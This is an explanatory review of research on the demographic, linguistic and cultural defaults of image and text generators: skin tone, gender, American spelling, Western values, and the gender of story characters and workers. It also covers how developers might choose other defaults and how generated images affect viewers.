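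The team measured skew as the average distance from equal shares. For gender, this was 27.3 points in emergencies and 15.5 in matching scenes without one. Gemini 3.1 Flash Image scored 9.3, or a split of about 59 to 41, while FLUX.1-dev and a version of Qwen-Image that the team ran itself scored nearly 45, or about 95 to 5. Given the totals, FLUX.1-dev must have shown mostly men here, although it showed mostly women as surgeons. The paper is unclear about how many images each commercial model's score is based on, so small differences between those models may mean little.

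### How light is "light"?

Medium skin was the most common tone in the emergency scenes, for 68% of victims and 50% of bystanders. Much of the apparent conflict with the 96% white result for Gemini and GPT comes from definitions. Tang and colleagues count steps 4 to 6 on the Monk scale as medium. Gemini's average in Balestri's test was between 4 and 5, so many faces that DeepFace labels white would count as medium here. Dark skin (step 7 and up) was rare in the emergency scenes too, at 5% of victims and 6% of bystanders.

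In *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026) use a different cut-off, counting steps 1 to 5 as light. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, OpenAI's GPT-5 Image-mini and xAI's Grok 2 for portraits of people in 210 occupations, each described as "from a high income family" or "from a low income family". GPT-5 mini, a language model that can read images, labelled the skin tones. On photographs of people whose tones were known, its labels had been closer to the correct ones than those of any of 60 human volunteers.

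| Generator | Light skin, high income | Light skin, low income |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 100% | 83.7% |
| GPT-5 Image-mini | 97.9% | 59.7% |
| Grok 2 | 91.4% | 65.0% |
| All three | 96.4% | 69.4% |

These aren't pure defaults, because the prompts state the family's income. Some of the job titles also suggest a place, such as "boda boda driver", an East African term for a motorcycle taxi driver. Those titles may produce more dark-skinned people overall than ordinary prompts would, but they can't explain the difference between the columns, since every job appears in both. Switching only the word "high" or "low" moved the average skin tone by about 1.5 steps for Gemini and GPT, and by 0.8 for Grok. Stricter instructions about the background and expression reduced the gap only slightly, if at all.

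The ranking of companies also depends on the method. Balestri found that people in Google's images had darker skin than those in OpenAI's, while Maurya and colleagues found the reverse at both income levels. The two studies used the same Google model but different OpenAI models, prompts and ways of measuring skin tone.

### The newest systems

Google and OpenAI have both released successors to the generators in Balestri's test. Evidence about them is still limited, and it doesn't suggest that the defaults have disappeared. Dai and colleagues scored four generators from 0 to 5 on how strongly their pictures of neutral scenes leaned towards a stereotype. GPT Image 2 had the highest score, at 3.49, ahead of Qwen-Image (3.39), Stable Diffusion 3 (3.22) and Google's Nano Banana 2 (3.16). GPT Image 2 scored higher than Qwen-Image even though the test used scenes where Qwen-Image leaned towards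 the stereotype. It also matched the prompt in 99.6% of its pictures, so a model can follow instructions almost perfectly and still have strong defaults for details the prompt leaves out.

Nano Banana 2 (Gemini 3.1 Flash Image) had the lowest score, but it returned no picture for 21% of requests, mostly ones about race, religion or profession. If those requests would have produced its most stereotyped images, the score understates how much the model stereotypes.

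Google's separate Imagen line strongly defaults to white people. Mucher and colleagues compared Imagen 4 Fast with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and FLUX Schnell. Their prompts used 50 places, 50 occupations and 50 surnames to hint at race without naming it, and they compared the images with population data for each. Imagen overrepresented white people more than the other two models did and gave people lighter and more uniform skin. For surnames and places, it also had the largest gap between the share of Black people in the images and their share of the population.

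Comparisons over time are difficult because almost every audit uses its own prompts and classifier. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) used the same prompts on 27 systems released between 2022 and 2026, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2 and Midjourney v8. The paper is mainly about beauty, but 21,060 of its 51,300 pictures come from prompts that leave out the person's origin, sex or occupation. Using the same prompts throughout makes it possible to track a default from one version to the next.

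### Data or tuning?

The contrast between race and gender looks like a clue to the cause. If most generators show white people but disagree about gender, the racial skew likely comes from something they share, such as the web, and the gender differences must come from something that varies, such as each company's tuning. Balestri similarly guesses that Google may have tried to counteract the male skew of its data and overshot, while OpenAI's male default may follow the uncurated web more closely.

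The overcorrection theory has a serious weakness. A company that tuned its generator for diversity would presumably have worked on race too, yet Gemini produced no Black or Asian people in 1,600 pictures. Weinmann and colleagues also suggest that efforts against bias, such as OpenAI's, could explain the surplus of women in their test, but OpenAI's DALL·E 3 was the only generator that produced about as many women as men. SDXL produced 87.5% women for "person" and none for "competent person", which a deliberate correction would not easily explain.

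Tuning could produce a female default without any such aim. If the people who judge pictures during training prefer attractive young women, the model will learn to show them more often. This would fit both the young faces and Gemini's surplus of women. But none of these audits tests this explanation, and it would not account for GPT's mostly male results.

The same mechanism could give different companies' models the same racial default but different gender defaults. Suppose that 56% of the people in a training set are white, that the other groups make up 14%, 10%, 8%, 6% and 6%, and that 55% of the people are men. If training and sampling together raise these shares to the third power and rescale them, white people rise to 97% of the output, but men rise only to 65%. White people so outnumber each other group that moderate sharpening makes them nearly all of the output. The male majority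 is small enough that another company's data could easily be 55% women instead, and its output would then be 65% women.

The numbers are invented, but they show that opposite gender defaults don't require opposite policies. This explanation probably doesn't account for the 99% women that Gemini showed for "a person", because turning a 55% majority into 99% would take an exponent of about 23. A strong skew in Google's data for that kind of prompt, a rewritten prompt or deliberate tuning is more likely.

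Accelerated generators, which developers train to imitate a slower model in fewer steps, provide some evidence that later training can shift these defaults. Yin and colleagues compared such versions with the slower originals on 32 occupations. A Turbo version's gender skew was 0.070 stronger than its original's, and the distance between their skin-tone distributions was 0.111 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two other methods, LCM and Lightning, left the gender skew unchanged and shifted skin tone by 0.038 and 0.016. These changes are all far smaller than the gap between Gemini and GPT.

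Hunyuan defaults to Asian people, so a white default isn't inevitable. Wei and colleagues take this as proof that a developer can match a model to its intended users, but they can't tell how Tencent, Hunyuan's developer, achieved it or whether it tried to. Hunyuan's training images may simply have shown more Asian people.

Outsiders can't settle the matter because Gemini and GPT differ in their training pictures, captions, filters, networks, tuning and hidden prompt rewriting. Open models such as FLUX and Qwen-Image let researchers control the settings and avoid hidden rewriting, but their developers haven't published the training data either. Google or OpenAI could test the tuning explanation fairly easily by running Balestri's four prompts on a generator before and after tuning, with prompt rewriting switched off, and comparing both sets of results with the people in the training pictures.

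## Which language, culture and characters text models choose by default

A chatbot that answers in English has to write either "color" or "colour", even if the user doesn't say which country's English to use. Spelling is a clean test of whether text models have an American default, because the two forms mean the same thing and researchers can count both in the training data and in the models' answers. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms and checked which form each stage of building a model favored.

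### "Color" and "colour" from data to answer

Some of the pairs differ only in spelling, while others are different words for the same thing, like "apartment" and "flat". For each pair, Nayeem and Rafiei counted both forms in six collections of training text and calculated

American share = American form ÷ (American form + British form)

Spelling is the safer measure, because many British words, including "flat", have other meanings that Americans also use.

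To judge whole passages, the two researchers built a program called DiAlign. It cuts a text into overlapping phrases of two to five words, skips those that contain names, and looks up how often each phrase appears in American and British books. Each phrase gets a score of

log₂(American frequency ÷ British frequency)

DiAlign gives more weight to phrases whose frequencies differ greatly between American and British books. A phrase twice as common in American books adds a third of a point to the American total, and one eight times as common adds 2.3 points. Phrases that contain one of the known pairs count extra. DiAlign classifies a text as American if the American total is larger than the British one. It correctly classified 93% of 1,500 news passages, half from HuffPost and half from the BBC.

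| Training collection | American share, spelling | American share, vocabulary | Text that DiAlign classed as American |
|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus (books) | 86.8% | 75.0% | 79.9% |
| Wikipedia | 72.9% | 61.4% | 72.2% |
| C4 (web pages) | 75.1% | 67.0% | 73.7% |
| RefinedWeb (web pages) | 77.3% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| RedPajama (mixed, sample) | 76.0% | 66.1% | 72.4% |
| Dolma (mixed, sample) | 77.3% | 67.8% | 75.1% |

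American English forms are more common everywhere, by about three to one for spelling on web pages. These figures compare one kind of English with another, so English's share of the web doesn't affect them.

Whether a three-to-one ratio of American to British forms is a skew depends on the reference distribution. Nayeem and Rafiei test against an even split. The United States has about five times as many people as Britain, so American forms would be slightly underrepresented if the reference were the population of those two countries. But schools and government in India, Nigeria, Australia and many other countries also use British conventions as the standard, and American forms are heavily overrepresented if the reference includes their populations.

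The data for later training leans further towards American English. In 21 public datasets of example answers, preferences and safety judgments, 76.2% of 28.9 million matched words were American. The share was 80.9% in the datasets for preference tuning, reward models and safety, higher than either word measure for any of the web collections.

The next stage is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. It usually gives common strings their own token and breaks rarer ones into pieces, so a form that is rare in the data tends to need more tokens. GPT-4o's tokenizer uses an average of 2.65 tokens for an American spelling and 2.77 for the British one, and 2.21 and 2.57 for American and British vocabulary. Of the nine tokenizers tested, eight used fewer tokens for American spellings and all nine did for American vocabulary. A developer who reuses an American company's tokenizer can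 inherit its treatment of British words. StableLM 2 comes from a British developer, but its tokenizer, one of the nine, splits every word on the list exactly as GPT-4's does.

Nayeem and Rafiei then measured how probable models find each form. They wrote pairs of sentences that differ only in the regional form and calculated the loss for each sentence:

loss = −(1 ÷ number of tokens) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)

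A higher loss means the model assigns the sentence a lower probability. The British sentences had the higher average loss in all ten models tested, the base and post-trained versions of five model families. The tokenizer's extra splitting can't explain this result, because the researchers compared only pairs with equal numbers of tokens. The gap was wider after post-training in every family. This is consistent with the more American data used at that stage, but the researchers caution that proving the cause would take a controlled experiment.

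Finally, they removed questions that contained any of the paired words and had ten models answer the rest in about 50 words, asking once for "English" and once for "British English". For six of the models, the table shows the percentage of answers to encyclopedic questions that DiAlign classed as American.

| Model | Developer's country | "English" | "British English" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 79.0 | 45.3 |
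| Llama 3.3 70B | United States | 74.7 | 47.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 74.7 | 41.7 |
| Mistral Small 24B | France | 73.7 | 48.0 |
| Falcon3 7B | United Arab Emirates | 73.7 | 66.0 |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | United Kingdom | 74.0 | 69.7 |

The developer's country makes almost no difference to what a model produces by default. Asking for British English changes the output of the larger models a lot but has little effect on the smallest ones, perhaps because they are worse at following instructions.

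By DiAlign's measure, the models' default answers are about as American as the training data. It classed between 72% and 75% of the web and mixed collections as American, and between 66% and 79% of the default answers. The defaults show none of the extreme narrowing found in the models' metaphors about time. The match could be partly a coincidence, because a 50-word answer may contain no word that Americans and Britons spell differently, and DiAlign then has to rely on slight differences in phrasing. It can class such answers either way, which pulls the percentages towards the middle. A model that never wrote "colour" could therefore still score well below 100% American, and the 45% for GPT-4o doesn't mean that it ignored the request for British English in 45% of its answers.

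### Culture when the prompt names no country

Cultural defaults are harder to measure than spelling because no list of matched pairs exists. The first large comparisons, by Atari and colleagues, Durmus and colleagues, and Tao and colleagues in 2023 and 2024, used opinion surveys. They compared language models' answers with those of people in many countries and found that the models' answers were most like Western ones. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) reports that, in work by Santurkar and colleagues, models' opinions on US policy were closest to those of younger, liberal Americans with a college education, which suggests that even "American" is too broad a description.

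The main objection to these studies is that a model's survey answers change with the wording of the question. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) found a Western default with generic prompts, but how closely a model matched a given country depended strongly on the prompt. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) asked models to estimate how people in different societies judge everyday behaviour. When the prompt referred to students instead of people in general, GPT-5's new estimates correlated with its old ones at only 0.73, so the two sets share about half their variation. But with three different prompts, all four models understated how much societies differ. A model's exact position on a cultural map is therefore unreliable, but its tendency to make countries too similar is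 probably real.

Creative writing tasks can test a model's defaults without survey questions. In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to complete sentences such as "Time is like ..." with a metaphor grounded in the culture of the United States, Japan, China, India or Brazil. A sixth version of the prompt named no culture. They collected 20 answers in English for each of five concepts under each version, 600 in total. They converted the answers to embeddings, averaged each set of 20, and measured whether the average for the prompt that named no culture was closer to the American average than to each of the others.

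| Concept | Default closer to the US than to | Default closer than the US to |
|---|---|---|
| Time | India, Brazil | – |
| Death | China, India, Brazil | – |
| Freedom | India | Brazil |
| Success | – | Japan |
| Family | – | – |

The default was significantly closer to the American metaphors in six of the 20 comparisons and to another country's in two. The other 12 showed no clear difference. The evidence is strong for death and fairly strong for time. Both results for freedom and the one for success only just passed the usual 5% threshold. With 20 tests, about one is likely to pass by chance.

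The metaphors suggest another reading of the result for death. Seventeen of the 20 Indian answers described death as a clay pot breaking and the air inside rejoining the sky, an image from Hindu philosophy. Most of the Chinese answers described a fallen leaf returning to its roots. A set that repeats one distinctive image will be far from almost any general set of metaphors. The default may be close to the American answers because the word "American" adds little to the prompt, much as captions rarely mention that someone is white. This would still be a kind of American default, but the model's default metaphors for death need not be especially American. The study tested only one model, and its researchers call it preliminary.

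Other tests find a default that is Western without being particularly American. *CCD-Bench* (2025) gave 17 popular models dilemmas with several acceptable answers, each reflecting the values of a different group of countries. All 17 models chose the answer for Nordic Europe most often, in 20.2% of cases on average. They chose the answers for Eastern Europe and for the Middle East and North Africa in fewer than 6%. Preferences for the English-speaking group varied more between models. The number of Nordic web pages is too small to easily explain the preference for Nordic values. Preference tuning might favour the mild, egalitarian tone of such answers, but the test doesn't separate the effects of different training stages.

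Markedness also appears in descriptions of culture. In the Culture-Gen study, as summarised in *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026), Li and colleagues had models write about eight topics. When the prompt named no culture, the results were closest to those for Western regions. The models often used the word "traditional" to describe non-Western cultures but used it comparatively rarely for Western ones.

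### Asking in Arabic or Chinese

Text models can keep their Western default when working in Arabic, the best-known test of prompts in other languages. If English pages caused the default, such prompts might remove it, because the model would draw more on pages in the prompt's language. *Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous and colleagues, 2023) introduced CAMeL, a set of tests for cultural bias in Arabic text. According to a summary in *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (Plum, Lutgen and colleagues, 2025), models often used Western names, foods and customs where an Arab setting called for local ones. They also struggled to adapt stories to Arab settings.

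Models built specifically for Arabic had the same problem, so a large share of English in the training data can't be the only cause. Naous and colleagues found that common sources of Arabic training text are poorly suited to teaching a model about Arab culture. Arabic Wikipedia articles, for instance, can be about Western films or footballers. A developer could therefore add more Arabic text without adding much about Arab life.

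The tokenizer may also contribute. In a later study, Naous and Xu found that models handled some Arabic names and words poorly because those terms have several meanings. A tokenizer trained on Arabic and other languages that share its script can also confuse their words. Larger vocabularies could make these problems worse.

Newer studies find that the prompt's language has an effect, though usually a modest one. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* found that prompting in the local language brought the models' estimates slightly closer to people's real answers, raising the correlation with real differences between societies by 0.04 to 0.12. It also removed 22% to 69% of the shortfall in variation, depending on the model. The models described societies as more different from one another, but did not become much more accurate about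 how they differ.

Results from comparing English and Chinese prompts are just as mixed. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) scored models on Hofstede's dimensions, which are scales for national culture such as acceptance of unequal power. GPT's and DeepSeek's scores each differed significantly between languages on two dimensions, but most other scores did not. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) tested models on tasks from cross-cultural psychology. Some of the small differences it found between languages matched those between Chinese and Western people, but the difference in how models interpreted a scene went the other way.

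Naming a country in a prompt affects the values in a model's answers more than using that country's language. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) scored answers from three models on a scale from individualist to collectivist. English prompts that named no country produced the most individualist answers. Stating the user's country moved the scores towards collectivism by 0.5 to 1.2 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. Also using the country's language moved Claude's scores further towards collectivism, moved Gemini's back towards individualism, and barely changed the third model's.

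As with images, users outside the United States may therefore have to name their country to get a local answer. Writing in Japanese may not be enough to get an answer that reflects a Japanese point of view.

### Why developers may not add more languages

Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, argue that developers have little reason to correct the imbalance between languages. They first estimated how much of open models' training data is in English. Few developers publish this, so Takase and Honda had each model generate 100,000 texts from an empty prompt and ran a language detector on the results. The percentages in the table below are their estimates, except those for Llama 2, which Meta published.

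| Source | English | Chinese | Japanese | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (sample) | 43.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 48.7 |
| Llama 2 | 89.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 92.3 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 74.9 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 20.9 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 73.4 | 22.8 | 0.4 | 3.4 |
| LLM-jp-3 (Japan) | 63.4 | 0.1 | 36.4 | 0.1 |

The models' training data appears to contain a much higher share of English than Common Crawl does. Even Qwen 3, from a Chinese developer, and LLM-jp-3, from a Japanese one, produced mostly English.

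The method assumes that a model's output has the same mix of languages as its training data. Takase and Honda checked this against Llama 2's published figures and found a rank correlation of about 0.8. The method therefore puts the languages in roughly the right order, but a rank correlation doesn't show whether the percentages are right. If models exaggerate the majority language when they start from an empty prompt, the estimates for English are too high. Even so, Llama 2's published figures put English at 89.7% of its training data, more than twice English's share of Common Crawl.

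Their argument about incentives depends on the difference between translated tests whose answers are the same everywhere, such as school mathematics, and tests about one country's culture. Takase and Honda compared models on both kinds of test in Japanese, and measured training compute as the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. Scores on the translated tests rose with the logarithm of total compute, whatever language the training text was in, while scores on Japanese culture rose with the logarithm of the compute used on Japanese text alone.

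Sarashina2.2, a Japanese model with 3 billion parameters, was trained on an estimated 2.3 trillion tokens of Japanese. Qwen2.5 has 32 billion parameters but was trained on only about 144 billion tokens of Japanese. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 scored higher on mathematics problems in Japanese (76.0 to 60.4), but Sarashina2.2 scored higher on JAQKET, a test of knowledge about Japan (68.2 to 49.9).

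A developer who wants high scores on translated mathematics tests can therefore train on more English text, which is easier to find, and the Japanese scores will rise too. The model's knowledge of Japan will improve much less, but the usual tests don't measure that knowledge. Some even reward knowledge of the United States. MMLU, a common general-knowledge test that developers translate into many languages, includes questions on US history and law.

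Further training a finished model on Japanese text improved its cultural knowledge about as much as the same amount of Japanese text would have improved a new model's, so this approach also doesn't reduce the amount of text needed. A version of Llama 3.1 rose from 30.7 to 58.3 on one of the cultural tests after training on 210 billion extra tokens of Japanese, but this required obtaining the text and paying for the training.

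The argument is plausible but indirect. The evidence covers one language and models of up to 32 billion parameters, and the fitted lines explain only about 60% of the variation between models. Takase and Honda also have no evidence of what developers consider when they choose data. A company that wants paying customers in Japan has a reason to add Japanese text even if no benchmark rewards it. What a model knows can also differ from what it produces by default. A model could answer every question about Japanese weddings correctly and still write about a white dress and a church when a user asks for "a wedding".

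### Bears, dogs and 2% female characters

Text models have defaults for the people and places in their stories, and for animals that behave like people. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) gave six models the start of a story in which an animal says it must go somewhere, such as "I must go to the river", and asked for up to three more sentences. They used seven animals, four destinations and two or three temperature settings, and collected 23,800 stories. A program found the pronouns that referred to the animal. "Neutral" in the table includes stories that used "it" or only the animal's name.

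| Author of the story | Female | Male | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 34.3% | 62.0% |
| OLMo3 | 3.2% | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.8% | 40.2% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.8% | 65.2% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 62.7% | 35.6% |
| Mistral Medium | 0.2% | 27.9% | 71.9% |
| All six models | 2.2% | 40.6% | 57.2% |
| 1,327 people | 13.4% | 39.8% | 46.7% |

The people in the last row were readers of The Pudding, an online magazine that had run the same experiment for an article on children's books. Finkley and colleagues conclude that models were six times less likely than people to create a female animal. Their comparison includes all the models' stories, but the human stories were all set at a river. In the models' river stories, 2.8% of the animals were female, so the fairer ratio is just under five, which hardly changes the conclusion.

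Published books have far more female animals than either group. For The Pudding's *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025), Walsh and the magazine's journalists read about 300 popular picture books and recorded more than 800 animal characters. Of these, 66.1% were male, 31.3% were female and 2.6% were neither. Among common animals, only birds, ducks and cats were more often female.

Much of the difference between the books and the short stories comes from how often the animal has a gender. Among animals with a gender, 32% are female in the books, 25% in the human stories and 8% in the models' river stories. If models learned mainly from books like these and reproduced their proportions, about a third of their gendered animals would be female. Web text may have fewer female animals than picture books, but people given the same short prompt chose a female three times as often as the models did. The models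 seem to amplify the skew in their training data, although nobody has counted the animals in it.

Walsh suspects that companies use neutrality to avoid gender bias. "In doing so, they've basically erased female animal characters," she told UW News (2026), in *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories*. Companies may have that motive, but a model could also have learned to leave animals ungendered from ordinary text, because English speakers often call animals "it". People also left most of their birds without a gender.

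The second half fits the figures less well. OLMo3 was the most neutral model and had the second-highest share of female animals, while GPT-5.1 was the least neutral and had one of the lowest. In the river stories, the models left a dog's gender out less often than people did (35.9% against 43.3%). Yet only 19 of the models' 3,400 dogs across all settings were female, compared with 12.7% of the dogs in the human stories. Neutral wording can't explain the shortage of female dogs, because the models gave most dogs a gender and almost always chose male. If developers stopped models from using "it", most of the newly gendered animals would probably be male.

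Temperature made little difference to the results. That would be expected if the models already give "he" nearly all of the probability when they choose a gender, since a small change in temperature can't change a split of 95 to 5 or more by much.

### Most of the lawyers are women

When the character is a human with a job, the default often reverses. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to write the opening of a story, including the main character's full name and one of 106 occupations. Each model wrote 75 stories per occupation in separate conversations, and a program inferred the characters' gender from their names. The team checked 3,000 stories by hand and found that the program had labeled 98.8% of them correctly.

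Women made up between about 65% and more than 80% of the main characters, depending on the model. They were at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men reached that share in only five. In many jobs with a fairly gender-balanced workforce, such as lawyer, the characters were mostly women.

In the animal test, GPT-4o produced roughly 14 male characters for every female one, but in this test it produced mostly female workers. So even one model can lack a general male or female default. Web text may well contain more male characters in both kinds of story, but something must have changed the result for workers.

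Chen and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning and preference tuning explain the higher share of women in newer models' stories. They tested GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from before such training was common, and found men in 82% of its stories. The comparison is suggestive, but the older and newer models also differ in size, data and much else. Comparing the base and tuned versions of the same model would be a stronger test. The request for a full name could also matter. If a model constantly reuses one name for a heroine, that alone would raise the share of women.

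Even with the extra women, the stories still reflected stereotypes about jobs. Chen and colleagues ranked the occupations by the share of men in the stories and compared this ranking with one from US labour statistics and another from a survey of which jobs people think of as male or female. All ten models' rankings were closer to the survey's. On Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.46 against the survey and 0.34 against the labour statistics. The difference was smaller for most models.

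A uniform shift towards female characters would produce this pattern. Suppose that tuning multiplies the odds of a female character by six for every job. Mechanics would go from 10% women to 40%, lawyers from 40% to 80% and nurses from 90% to 98%. The overall share of women would rise greatly, but the ranking of jobs by share of women would stay the same.

Models can also describe male and female characters differently. In *Biased Tales*, Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues found that generated children's stories contained 55% more details about appearance when the prompt described the main character as a girl rather than a boy. In *He's tinkering in his shed while she cries in the kitchen*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) informally tested four chatbots with 112 prompts and found that the chatbots tended to give men plans and ambitions, and women emotions and caring roles. A developer could increase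 the number of female characters without changing either pattern.

### One typical worker for each job

van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, examined both gender and ethnicity. They asked four models to "generate a profile" of a worker in the United States for each of 41 occupations. The profile had to include a name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary and short biography. Three models produced 10,000 profiles per occupation and DeepSeek produced 1,000, all in separate conversations. The table shows how often each model gave its most common answer in a typical occupation.

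| Model | Most common gender | Most common ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% | 97% |
| Mistral Medium | 100% | 86% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 89% | 62% |

Real occupations are much more mixed, with an average gender entropy of 0.66 bits, equivalent to a split of 83 to 17. Mistral's average is 0.15 bits, or about 98 to 2. These models mostly assign one gender to each job and repeat it, which is the narrow output expected from preference tuning.

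But in 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the gender the model usually chose was the minority in the real workforce, and in 20 of those it was female. Women are 23% of US chefs, but all four models made most chefs women. Gemini described 85% of software developers and 78% of engineers as women, compared with 20% and 15% in reality. Truck drivers and electricians remained mostly men. The paper's overall figures for women conflict. A simple average across occupations shows women slightly overrepresented, while a fitted line puts their share 6.1 percentage points too low in a typical job. The results for individual occupations are more informative than either summary.

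*Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) found a much smaller gender gap, of about two percentage points, in stories about workers in 25 occupational groups. These stories also leaned towards women, and the ethnicity gaps were larger, at more than ten points. The form of the request seems to have a large effect on the gender balance, as does the choice between "someone" and "a human being" in image prompts.

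The results for ethnicity are nearly the opposite of those for images. On average across occupations, the generated profiles underrepresented white workers by 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9 points compared with the real workforce. They overrepresented Hispanic workers by 17 points and Asian workers by 12 points. Some of the profiles were extreme stereotypes. Gemini made 99.9% of housekeepers Hispanic, although its overall variety was close to that of the real workforce. Mistral overstated the Asian share of biologists by 87 points.

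Part of the reason may be that the profile had to state an ethnicity. An image generator can show a white person without ever using the word "white", but a text model that has to fill in an ethnicity field probably draws on writing that mentions ethnicity. Because of markedness, such writing is more often about people who aren't white. This can't be the whole explanation, because writers often mention that someone is Black too, yet all four models produced too few Black workers. The default might be very different in a story that never mentions the character's ethnicity, where readers would have to guess the ethnicity from the name.

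## Should developers change the default, and what happened when they did

A developer who wants to change a default has to decide what should replace it. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) asked each of five image generators for ten pictures of a nurse. The people who labelled the pictures saw only Asian women in those from Google's Imagen 4 and only white women in those from Stable Diffusion XL Turbo. The nurses from DALL·E 3 also all looked Asian, but 70% of them were men. Hardly anyone would choose one of these sets, but people disagree about what the nurses should look like instead.

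### Ten nurses, five targets

One option is to match the world's population. By the estimates used earlier, a set of ten nurses would have five women and five men, and one of the ten would be white, two Black and seven from other groups. This suits a product that people use in almost every country, because it favours no nation. But it ignores who works as a nurse. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, so a set that also matched the world on age would include two or three children in uniform. A developer would have to choose which attributes to match, and couldn't make that choice from population figures.

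A generator could match the user's own country instead. An American asking for ten nurses would get about six who are white, and someone in Japan would nearly always get ten who look Japanese. Greek and Japanese users, who had to name their country to get familiar pictures in the Basu study, would no longer need to. However, the developer has to guess which country the user has in mind, and the guess will be wrong for a teacher in Ohio preparing a lesson about Kenya. Small minorities would also remain hard to find, since a group that makes up 2% of a population would appear in only 18% of sets of ten.

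Matching the real workforce would produce pictures of nine women and one man, because close to nine in ten nurses in the United States are women. The pictures would give viewers an accurate impression of nursing's gender balance. The objection is that the workforce reflects past barriers and expectations, which the pictures would pass on to the next generation. For many prompts, the statistics don't exist or measure the wrong thing. *Who Defines Fairness?* rejects arrest records as a target for "a person suspected of a crime" because they partly reflect how the police work.

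Equal shares require no statistics and include every listed group, even those that have historically been excluded. The ten nurses would again be five women and five men, which shows men at four or five times their real rate in the United States. For race, the result depends on which categories are listed. White nurses would get two or three of the ten places with four racial categories, but only one or two with the seven in FairFace. A set with equal numbers could still portray groups unequally, for example by showing older male nurses and younger female ones. Scimex's *AI picks up gender and age stereotypes found online* describes an analysis of 1.4 million online images in which women looked younger than men across occupations and social roles.

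Finally, the system could ask the user what the nurses should look like, or offer a choice of targets in its settings. This avoids imposing one answer on everyone, but few people want to answer questions before every picture, and those who skip them still get a default. The system in *Who Defines Fairness?* lets users choose a target but still needs a default. In the paper's experiments, it uses global statistics where it can find them and equal shares of skin types where it can't. *Who Defines Fairness?* also acknowledges that users could choose a target that excludes people.

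The choice depends partly on how the pictures affect viewers. If viewers treat them as information about nursing, nine women and one man is the accurate set. If seeing men in the job makes it seem more open to men, the case for five women and five men is stronger. Both arguments assume that defaults affect people, which researchers have begun to test.

### What viewers learn from pictures

The best-known experiment used ordinary web images instead of generated ones. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, began by collecting the top 100 Google Images results for each of 3,495 social categories, such as "nurse" and "neighbour". They paid people to label the gender of the faces. For the 685 occupations they could match to US statistics, men averaged about 57.5% of the faces, compared with 54% of the workers.

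They then recruited 450 Americans for an experiment whose plan they had published in advance, and 423 finished it. Participants in two groups used Google to look up 22 occupations, randomly chosen from a list of 54, and uploaded a description of each. One group searched for pictures and the other searched for text in Google News. A control group looked up unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. After each upload, everyone rated which gender they associated with an occupation, from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

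The picture group's ratings were on average 0.06 further from zero than those of the text and control groups, which hardly differed from each other. If −1 means all women and 1 means all men, 0.06 equals 3 percentage points, the difference between an impression of 60% men and one of 63%. The gap was much larger for some occupations, such as "model", which had an average rating of −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the picture group.

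Pictures had a stronger effect than texts partly because a text can leave out a doctor's gender, which a photograph usually shows. But the effect of pictures was still stronger when the texts also specified gender (0.41 against 0.35).

The participants also took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair men with science and women with the liberal arts. The picture group showed a stronger bias than the control group, and still did three days later. The difference from the text group wasn't statistically significant. Guilbeault and colleagues call these results suggestive because researchers dispute the test's reliability and the scores were less stable across their own studies.

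The 0.06 is better established, but participants gave their ratings just after choosing a picture, so some may have reported what they had just seen instead of what they believed. The experiment also compared pictures with text, so it did not test whether balanced pictures would have a different effect from skewed ones.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked Stable Diffusion for headshots of "a financial manager", and 85% of the results showed white men. Participants then looked at photographs of six people (a man and a woman each from white, Asian and Black groups) and picked the one most likely to be a financial manager, repeating this 100 times with different faces. Next they viewed Stable Diffusion's images of financial managers, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and then repeated the task.

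Before the exposure, participants picked the white man 32.4% of the time, about twice as often as chance, and afterwards they picked him 38.2% of the time. Picks of Asian women fell from 20.2% to 17.1%, which accounts for more than half of the increase. A control group that viewed abstract patterns instead picked the white man 28.4% of the time before and 27.3% after.

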